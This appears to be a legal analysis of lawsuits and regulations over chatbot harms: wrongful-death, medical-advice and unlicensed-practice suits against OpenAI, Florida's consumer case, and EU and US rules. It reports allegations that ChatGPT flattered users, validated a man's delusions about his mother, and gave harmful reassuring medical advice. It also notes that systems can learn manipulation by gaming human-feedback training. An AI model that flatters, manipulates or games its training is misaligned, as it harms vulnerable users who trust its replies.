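The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the petition's breakdown of its eight cases. Five concern people aged 16 to 48 who died, two of them minors. In the other three, the plaintiffs survived and are suing over harm to themselves.

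### When a delusion harms someone else

The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegations in two suits about a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to the suit for Adams's estate, and validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to the suit for his own. Like the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, Adams was harmed by conversations she had no chance to read or correct.

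OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's case in state court. Judge Seeborg, who also decided the Meta advertising cases, refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that whether a company failed to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about, and that the risk that users will harm others may differ from the risk that they will harm themselves.

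That distinction could help OpenAI as well as the plaintiffs. Evidence that the company knew some users were suicidal does not show that it expected one of them to kill somebody else. OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

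A court can sometimes order a remedy before anyone has proved causation. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a further hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. Blocking an account is a modest remedy, but it is appropriate when someone can identify the danger in advance.

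### Where the California cases stand

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve cases, including those brought by the Raines and Suzanne Adams's estate. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank acting for the estate had opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the venue and put the cases on hold until a single judge could take over.

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 suits against OpenAI by June, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

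The plaintiffs may not need to prove that ChatGPT is a product. In earlier social media litigation, a California judge decided that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim proceed. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for a design without deciding who spoke, though OpenAI could still argue that a conversation differs from a feed of videos.

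### Why causation is hard to prove

A suicide rarely has one cause. Illness, trouble at home or school, isolation and chance can all contribute, and they also affect how much someone uses a chatbot. A person who is already getting worse may turn to ChatGPT more often, so heavy use before a death could be a symptom, a cause or both.

The scale of ChatGPT makes coincidences inevitable. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Peart and colleagues. The plaintiffs' petition puts weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025. Together, these figures give

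$$700{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}050{,}000$$

or about a million people a week. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes, so a death soon after a conversation does not by itself show that the conversation contributed. By the same arithmetic, a small increase in risk could cost many lives.

The chatbot may also help some of these people. In a British poll that Peart and colleagues cite, 20% of people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health said one had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9% said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are people's own accounts of cause and effect, but they make it harder to assume that chatbots always help or always harm. As in the persuasion experiments, an average would not show what happened to any particular person.

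A chatbot does not have to be the only cause of the harm. American courts often ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, and a victim's existing illness does not automatically excuse the defendant. Adam Raine's earlier problems, which OpenAI has pointed to, could therefore help either side. They offer another explanation for his death, but if he described them to ChatGPT, they also make the danger easier to foresee.

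Courts will have to decide how much a jury should hear about a family's private life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute in the social media cases over evidence of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. That evidence might alert jurors to a serious alternative cause they would otherwise overlook, but it might also lead them to blame the family and pay too little attention to the product. The families suing OpenAI will probably face the same dispute.

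### What conversation logs add

Chat logs give these cases a dated record of what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied, which injury suits over films or games lacked. The logs can show whether a harmful idea first appeared in the user's message or in the reply, whether the user resisted it, and how the replies changed as the user got worse. Sewell's therapist did not have his chat logs and suspected the wrong technology.

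Both sides can quote selectively from a long log. How much OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help matters depends on how many conversations there were and what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue the conversation that made one necessary. The father of the 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and he believes ChatGPT convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A jury would need the full text to judge who kept raising the subject, and even that would not show what his son was thinking.

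Peart and colleagues tested whether the way a user reveals warning signs affects a model's replies. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either together in one message or scattered through a 21-turn conversation. Across more than 7,400 conversations, the researchers checked whether six models responded as the support workers thought they should.

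| Models | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

A plaintiff with a design claim usually wants to show that a safer design was possible, and these results are relevant because two of the models did far better than the rest. They also suggest that a company could pass its own safety tests, if those tests put the warning signs in a single message, and still miss distress in ordinary use. But the conversations were scripted, and three support workers set the standard. The models are also newer than those in the first suits, so a court would have to ask what OpenAI could have built at the time.

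Experts in a lawsuit could run a similar test on a real log, giving the user's messages to a version of the model without memory or with less sycophantic training. The test would get less reliable as the conversation went on, because the real user would have written different messages in response to different replies. It could still show whether the design changed what ChatGPT wrote at key points in the conversation. It would be harder to tell whether a different reply would have changed what the person did next, and the jury would have to decide that from everything else known about the person's life.

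## Chatbots that give medical or legal advice

In most countries, practising medicine or law requires a licence. Someone who practises without one can break the law even if their advice was careful and correct. Several people who followed ChatGPT's medical advice, or their families, are now trying to use these rules against OpenAI. If this works, they will have less to prove about how carefully OpenAI built its chatbot, but they must still show that the advice caused harm.

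Licensing rules do not restrict general information, such as a medical encyclopedia's description of an illness. They apply when someone does a doctor's work of deciding what a particular patient has and what that patient should do. Within one conversation, ChatGPT can go from describing an illness to telling a user what they have and what to do about it.

### The pastor in the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), his health problems began in 2022, and the doctors he saw largely dismissed them. He started using GPT-4o in June 2024, at first to ask about subjects like geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare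 provider.

In February 2025, Winters asked ChatGPT about a prostate test. ChatGPT asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan. Winters also uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate things like blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. He alleges that as the conversations got longer, ChatGPT reminded him less often to see a doctor.

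By the summer he was having dizzy spells. ChatGPT advised him to stay in his recliner and avoid moving much, and said his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT called "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing complaints. Within hours, on 13 July 2025, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. He survived, but says he lost his career, his ministry and his home.

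Winters says he relied on ChatGPT in two ways. He stayed in the recliner, and his doctors thought the lack of movement had probably caused the clots. He also put off treatment, although his family urged him to seek it. The first claim looks easier to prove, because he can point to a specific instruction, his compliance and a medical opinion that connects them to the injury. For the second, he has to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time. His bad experiences with doctors explain why he trusted ChatGPT, but they also let OpenAI argue that he might have stayed at home anyway.

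CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's response that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) quotes the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis, or treatment". That defence would be stronger if ChatGPT had kept telling Winters so. If his account is right, it gave the warning when he asked about a numb thigh but played down what turned out to be the first sign of the embolism.

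### From a missing licence to a negligence claim

California prohibits anyone without a physician's certificate from practising medicine, attempting to, or claiming to. Winters wants to use this rule to prove negligence through a doctrine called negligence per se. Under California's rules of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. The defendant then has to prove that it took due care.

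The presumption would help a plaintiff a lot. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. If Winters establishes the four points, OpenAI will have to produce evidence of its own care.

OpenAI has several possible replies. The ban applies to a person who practises medicine, so a court would have to find that OpenAI practised it through ChatGPT, which again raises the question of attribution. OpenAI could also argue that the missing licence did not cause the embolism, since a licensed doctor could have given the same bad advice. Winters's lawyers answer that the state requires licences to protect patients from people without medical training. That does seem to be the law's purpose, but Winters will probably still need a doctor to testify that the advice was bad. Because he lives in Florida, a judge may also question whether California's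 licensing law protects him.

He also relies on a newer California law that bars the developer or deployer of an AI system from using words that imply its advice comes from a licensed human professional. But the law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it in July 2025.

The wording does not fit ChatGPT very well either. Winters argues that it wrote with the authority of a doctor and used his medical history as a doctor would. But sounding sure of a diagnosis is different from claiming to be a licensed human. The law would fit a chatbot character that claims a licence for itself, like the supposed therapists on Character.AI that Megan Garcia complained about. (Aesthetify's chatbot made a slightly different claim, since it invented specialist titles for the company's human doctors.)

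### Advice about drugs

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, has brought a similar claim over mental-health treatment. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026). He was hospitalized in 2025, soon after he started consulting it. He alleges that OpenAI violated California law.

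OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor would be awkward here, because Rosenthal had a doctor and ChatGPT allegedly supported him in disregarding his doctor's advice. His reliance on ChatGPT is harder to establish than Winters's. If Rosenthal had already made up his mind, ChatGPT may only have made him more comfortable with the decision. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that approval makes people surer of themselves, but the experiments were about quarrels, not medication. The timing proves little, since someone whose mental health is worsening has more reason to ask a chatbot about drugs.

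An earlier suit concerns Sam Nelson, a teenager who died in 2025. ChatGPT had told him he could safely combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's own case against OpenAI. Watwe (2026), in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, reports that the family is also suing under California's new law on AI that appears to hold a licence. They want damages and an order requiring OpenAI to pause its healthcare products. The family's case has the same problem with dates as Winters's.

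A suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy may avoid that problem, because she died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They too accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence. The facts also fit the older licensing law unusually well. California exempts some unlicensed health practitioners from that law, but only if they disclose that they have no licence and, among other limits, do not recommend stopping prescribed drugs.

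### The insurer and the dozens of motions

In the best-known suit over legal advice, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over what ChatGPT told Graciela Dela Torre, who had been in a dispute with the insurer over disability benefits. She settled the dispute in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports the insurer's claim that ChatGPT pushed her to breach the settlement and to file dozens of motions that "serve no legitimate legal or procedural purpose".

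If this is true, the insurer has a real grievance, since it had to deal with all those motions. But licensing rules exist mainly to protect clients from incompetent lawyers, and Nippon Life was Dela Torre's opponent, not a client. Under a test like California's, it would struggle to show that it belongs to the protected group. Dela Torre also chose to file the motions, and judges have ways of dealing with that. They already fine lawyers who cite cases that ChatGPT invented, including one in California who had to pay $10,000.

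Nippon Life could reply that a lawyer who encouraged a client to file dozens of pointless motions would risk losing their licence, while OpenAI faces no such risk because it has no licence. How much the insurer can prove will depend heavily on the chat logs. If Dela Torre kept asking for a way to reopen her case and ChatGPT kept supplying one, that looks like sycophancy, and it would be hard to establish whether the pressure to keep filing came from her or from ChatGPT.

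### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

A state can sue without finding an injured user. Florida, like other states, prohibits deceptive business practices. Its courts define these as representations, omissions or practices "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Like the German rule applied against Aesthetify, this test concerns a statement's likely effect on people in general, so the state does not have to prove that a particular person believed it.

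Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the suit as the first of its kind by an American state and notes that Uthmeier is also running a criminal investigation into the company. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is safe, can handle complex tasks and is adequately tested, and of failing to warn people about its dangers. He also considers ChatGPT's human manner deceptive, because it calls itself "I" and uses emotional language.

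Uthmeier treats ChatGPT's own words as the deceptive statement only in this last accusation. In the others, he quotes some of its false answers, such as telling a user "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant), as evidence that OpenAI's marketing is untrue. This gets around the attribution problem, since OpenAI can hardly deny that its advertisements are its own statements.

The accusation about testing is probably the easiest of the five to settle with documents and witnesses. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety tests for GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before Google's rival model, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. This allegation is also central to the attempt to hold Altman personally liable.

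The accusation about complex tasks is weaker, because ChatGPT can do many of them. OpenAI's advertisements showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and its social media posts promoted it for managing healthcare. Uthmeier's stronger argument is that these advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI does warn users inside ChatGPT, and such warnings helped it defend against Walters's lawsuit, so a court may have to decide whether a warning in the product makes up for an advertisement without one. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may be too obvious a boast to deceive anyone.

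Some of the evidence has also aged. Uthmeier cites a study from October 2025 in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. Four months later, the best chatbot in Suzgun and colleagues' test answered more than 90% of its questions about the news correctly. That test was multiple-choice, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a court should ask which version of ChatGPT each advertisement was promoting.

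The experiments do little to support Florida's complaint about the chatbot's human manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like cues made a chatbot seem more human but did not make people trust it more overall. The effect on a lonely teenager could be quite different, and much of the complaint is about teenagers.

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes conduct the company should have known was deceptive. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 misled users, the maximum would be $1 billion. Uthmeier also wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, according to the privacy group EPIC.

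In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into seven technology companies over possible harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, Rinkerman reports. In Kun's terms, an investigation can supply the information that accountability requires, but nobody is punished unless the agency then brings a case.

### What people would lose without the advice

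Winters's history is a fair argument against stopping chatbots from giving medical advice. He had spent two years going from doctor to doctor before he got a diagnosis. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for medical advice, according to a figure his lawyers attribute to OpenAI, and many of them presumably cannot reach or afford a doctor. If OpenAI were liable for every piece of personal advice, it would probably make ChatGPT refuse such questions, and many people would go back to searching the web.

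How much people would lose without this advice depends on how good it is. Uthmeier cites a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues in which people who used AI got a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who tried to diagnose themselves. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The AI correctly sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Uthmeier presents the study as proof of danger, but it equally shows that the AI did no worse than self-diagnosis, which is the alternative many people have. The study counts more against the idea that people would lose something valuable.

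A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for medical questions, failed to recommend emergency care in a "significant number" of serious cases, according to Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him*. That is a serious fault in a health product. But models improve quickly, and the study may already understate how accurate the current ones are.

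Neither result settles whether people are better off with a chatbot, because that depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous symptom and 600 of them would go to hospital unprompted. A chatbot wrongly reassures 40 of those 600, who stay at home, and persuades 100 of the other 400 to go. Now 660 people get treatment instead of 600. The 40 have good reason to sue, but court records will not include the 100 who were helped. If the chatbot had instead reassured 100 and persuaded 40, only 540 people would get treatment. A judge who saw only the lawsuits could not tell whether the chatbot had raised or lowered the number of people treated.

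This doesn't mean the 40 should go without compensation. A company that profits from advising 230 million people can be expected to pay for careless mistakes, and a negligence rule would let it keep offering the advice. A strict licensing rule would prohibit the advice because ChatGPT cannot hold a medical licence. The ban would apply equally to a chatbot that outperformed every doctor and to one that told a man with blood clots to stay in his recliner.

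## Laws that set duties in advance in Europe and the United States

Licensing laws for doctors and lawyers are much older than chatbots, but since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have also passed laws with AI systems in mind. Many of these laws set duties for companies before anyone has complained, and regulators can enforce several of them without finding an injured user. They offer much less to someone who lost money by believing a false answer.

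### Testing the European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, bans a short list of practices. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One prohibits AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into harmful decisions. A company that violates it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

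The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* split this ban into four conditions. A company must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort somebody's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Finally, what the person does as a result must significantly harm them or somebody else, or there must be a reasonable likelihood that it will.

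Hackenburg and colleagues projected the most persuasive chatbot they could, combining the best model, instruction and training. If a company offered it to Europeans, nearly a third of its checkable claims would be inaccurate.

Its technique is hard to classify. The Commission exempts lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims and based on accurate information. This chatbot gives inaccurate information, and it would not be open either if it hid its purpose, as the chatbots in the petition experiments did. That alone does not make its technique a banned one. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and a stream of arguments doesn't obviously do that. The chatbot's technique looks closer to deceptive techniques, which present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

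The company could reply that its chatbot merely hallucinates. The Commission accepts that a system which "incidentally" gives false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. A company that had tuned its chatbot to persuade, knowing that this tends to lower accuracy, would have trouble calling the errors incidental. It would have a better argument that the errors did not cause the harm. The ban requires a plausible causal link between the deceptive technique and the distorted decision, and in the experiments the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people.

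Showing a distorted decision is easier for the regulator than for most of the people suing OpenAI. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can mislead under that law if a seller presents it in the wrong way. Salvi and colleagues' bookselling chatbots rarely invented anything, but they nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book compared with a search page. Because the test concerns the average consumer, a group average like this is the right kind of evidence.

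Most persuasive chatbots would not meet the ban's last condition, significant harm. Buying a ten-dollar novel or signing a petition does not significantly harm anyone, and it is hard to say what harm a voter suffers by changing their mind about basic income. Using the same sales technique to sell a ruinous investment could well be illegal. The Commission considers how many people a system affects, but says the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case". A chatbot that cost each of ten million people one euro would therefore probably not break the ban.

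Manipulation can break the law even if nobody intends it. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques when it finds ways to game training based on human feedback. OpenAI described something close to this after its April 2025 update led to flattery. For most users, the flattery did too little harm to meet the legal threshold, but it could have done enough to a user in a crisis. OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exception for companies that take precautions, because it had no test for sycophancy.

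The Commission's examples resemble the injury lawsuits more than the experiments. One is a well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise without rest or water until somebody has a heart attack. Another is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicide. Even in such cases, the company isn't responsible for harm that results from events in a user's life that it could neither foresee nor control, so the parties would again argue about causation. The Commission deliberately reads the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

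### The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Many other duties were due to start that day, but the AI Omnibus, a regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the ones for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Omnibus also added new prohibited practices to the Act, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

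That duty falls on the "provider", which the AI Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A clinic that hires a contractor to build a chatbot and offers it on its website under the clinic's name could therefore be a provider, even though the clinic did not train the model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are fairly specific about what counts as telling people they are talking to an AI. A plain notice near the text box counts, but a line in the terms and conditions does not, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice, legal assistance, complaints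 handling and AI companions. The chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is.

A company can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception strictly. It points out that people can know chatbots exist without recognising one when they use it, and it rules out the exception for systems open to a public that includes children or others less likely to notice. The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Anyone may complain to the national authority, but a complaint does not lead to compensation for the person who makes it.

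Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). These marks help software detect AI output, but readers may never see them.

None of these rules requires a chatbot's answers to be accurate. The overviews that accused the Munich publishers of running a scam carried the label "Overview with AI". Complying with Article 50 doesn't protect a company from other laws, so a business that clearly labelled its chatbot could still lose a case like Aesthetify's.

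### Whether the label makes people harder to persuade

The Commission hopes the notice will help people judge how far to trust what they read and avoid relying on it too much, but the experiments give little support for this.

In Cheng and colleagues' work on flattery, people trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but its approval swayed them just as much. Someone who feels more sceptical after seeing an AI label may therefore wrongly think it has protected them from being swayed.

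In most of the other persuasion experiments, people were openly using a chatbot, so telling them it was an AI would have added nothing. For example, Salvi and colleagues' chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books, and the shoppers knew they were talking to a machine. The persuasive effects in those studies therefore remain after disclosure.

Telling users about a chatbot's motives seems to have a little more effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a warning about political bias somewhat weakened ChatGPT's influence. Sponsorship labels had a small benefit in Salvi and colleagues' study, but it could have been due to chance. Article 50 does not generally require chatbots to disclose such motives, although the Commission wants AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying, to disclose whom they are acting for.

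The notice makes more sense as a defence against impersonation. A person who believes a cloned voice belongs to a relative may send money they would never send to a chatbot. Megan Garcia alleges that her son believed his Character.AI companions were real, and a label might matter more in a relationship that lasts many months than for advice read once. But the experiments on labels lasted minutes, so they cannot show whether repeated reminders would weaken an attachment like his.

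### How the code of practice treats manipulation

The AI Act also puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's 2026 framework uses the same four risks.

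The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The definition fits a covert political campaign well but accidental flattery badly, since nobody at OpenAI was pursuing a strategy when the company released the April update.

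The code treats a model's tendencies to manipulate and to hallucinate as possible sources of large-scale risk. Signatories must consider both when they analyse a model, but a high rate of false answers does not by itself breach the code.

The code's rules on testing are more demanding. A developer must try to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. A serious test of persuasion would therefore have to go beyond asking an ordinary chatbot to argue a case and allow for techniques like the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to choose a chatbot's replies. The code also generally requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find qualified ones.

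A developer must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but there is no agreed measure of how much persuasion is too much. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which signatories were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios. The developer must at least record its decision in writing, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

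### Software as a defective product

Victims seeking compensation will look instead to the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every care. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so earlier products stay under the old rules.

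Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, software now counts as a product whether or not it is part of a physical object, though English law probably still excludes chatbots. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that only sells the system under its own brand can also count as one, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on AI agents. A business could therefore owe compensation for software that it bought and cannot inspect.

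The directive covers only three kinds of harm, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists as death or personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A person with a diagnosed psychosis might qualify, but someone who was only misled and upset would not.

The list does not include money lost through a bad decision. It would not cover Jake Moffatt's overpriced flights, damage to the Munich publishers' reputation, or a customer's losses on shares that a chatbot recommended. ActuIA makes the same distinction for AI agents, using the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive would not change who bears those losses. People with claims like these have to rely on contract law, consumer law or ordinary negligence, where they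 may have to prove fault.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) normally requires a claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it lets courts presume a defect or causal link in some cases. A court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

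The rules would help somebody like Scott Winters, the pastor with the embolism. If he sued in Europe over a product the directive covered, OpenAI could not benefit from withholding its test results. The rules would help less in establishing what he would otherwise have done. A court can lower the standard of proof on causation because a machine is complicated, but much of the uncertainty in these cases is about the person.

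Unlike a maker of water heaters, a chatbot's maker can also argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product according to the directive's recitals, the part that explains how to read it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

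OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's wrong diagnosis is like the advice in the horseradish column, but a chatbot is harder to separate from its advice than a newspaper is. The court treated the advice as separate from the printed paper, which would have been the same object with any column in it. A chatbot's software exists to answer questions, and design choices about training, warnings and memory affect the answers it gives. Judge Conway drew a similar line between design and ideas in the Character.AI case. Until a European court decides, injured users cannot be sure that the directive covers the conversation itself.

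### The liability directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It would have applied to cases in which a victim has to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI produced. Victims could have claimed for financial losses wherever national law already compensated them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

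The presumption would have covered only the causal link between the company's fault and the AI's output. A claimant would still have had to show that the output led to the harm, and for a false answer this means showing that somebody believed it and acted on it.

Some politicians want to revive AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind one system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that the Parliament's centrist groups were split later in October over whether to revive the rules. A Green member told her colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The charger is a poor example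 of what is missing, because the Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers but not people who were told a wrong refund rule or whose reputations were ruined.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. California's AB 316 removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but sets no standards for how a chatbot should behave. California and New York have set duties for companion chatbots, which keep up a human-like relationship with their users. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. The table lists the main duties in each law as first enacted.

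| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | If a reasonable person would take it for a human, and always for users known to be minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours in a long conversation |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, with referral to crisis services | Reasonable efforts to detect and address it, with referral to crisis services |
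| Reports | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Who may sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher | Up to $15,000 a day |

California imposes additional duties when a company knows that a user is a minor. The company must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

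The right to sue is the biggest difference between the two laws. A Californian family can sue without waiting for an official to act, but it must show that the violation caused an injury. That is much easier to argue if a chatbot gave no crisis referral to someone who openly wrote about suicide than if the company missed a three-hour reminder. New York's attorney general can act on the missed reminder alone, but only if the office learns of it.

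Both laws leave out ordinary customer-service bots, so neither would have helped Moffatt. General-purpose assistants are a harder case. California's definition covers a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. People use ChatGPT for tasks such as spreadsheets, but the lawsuits against OpenAI describe users who treated it as their closest confidant, so a court could reasonably decide that California's law covers it.

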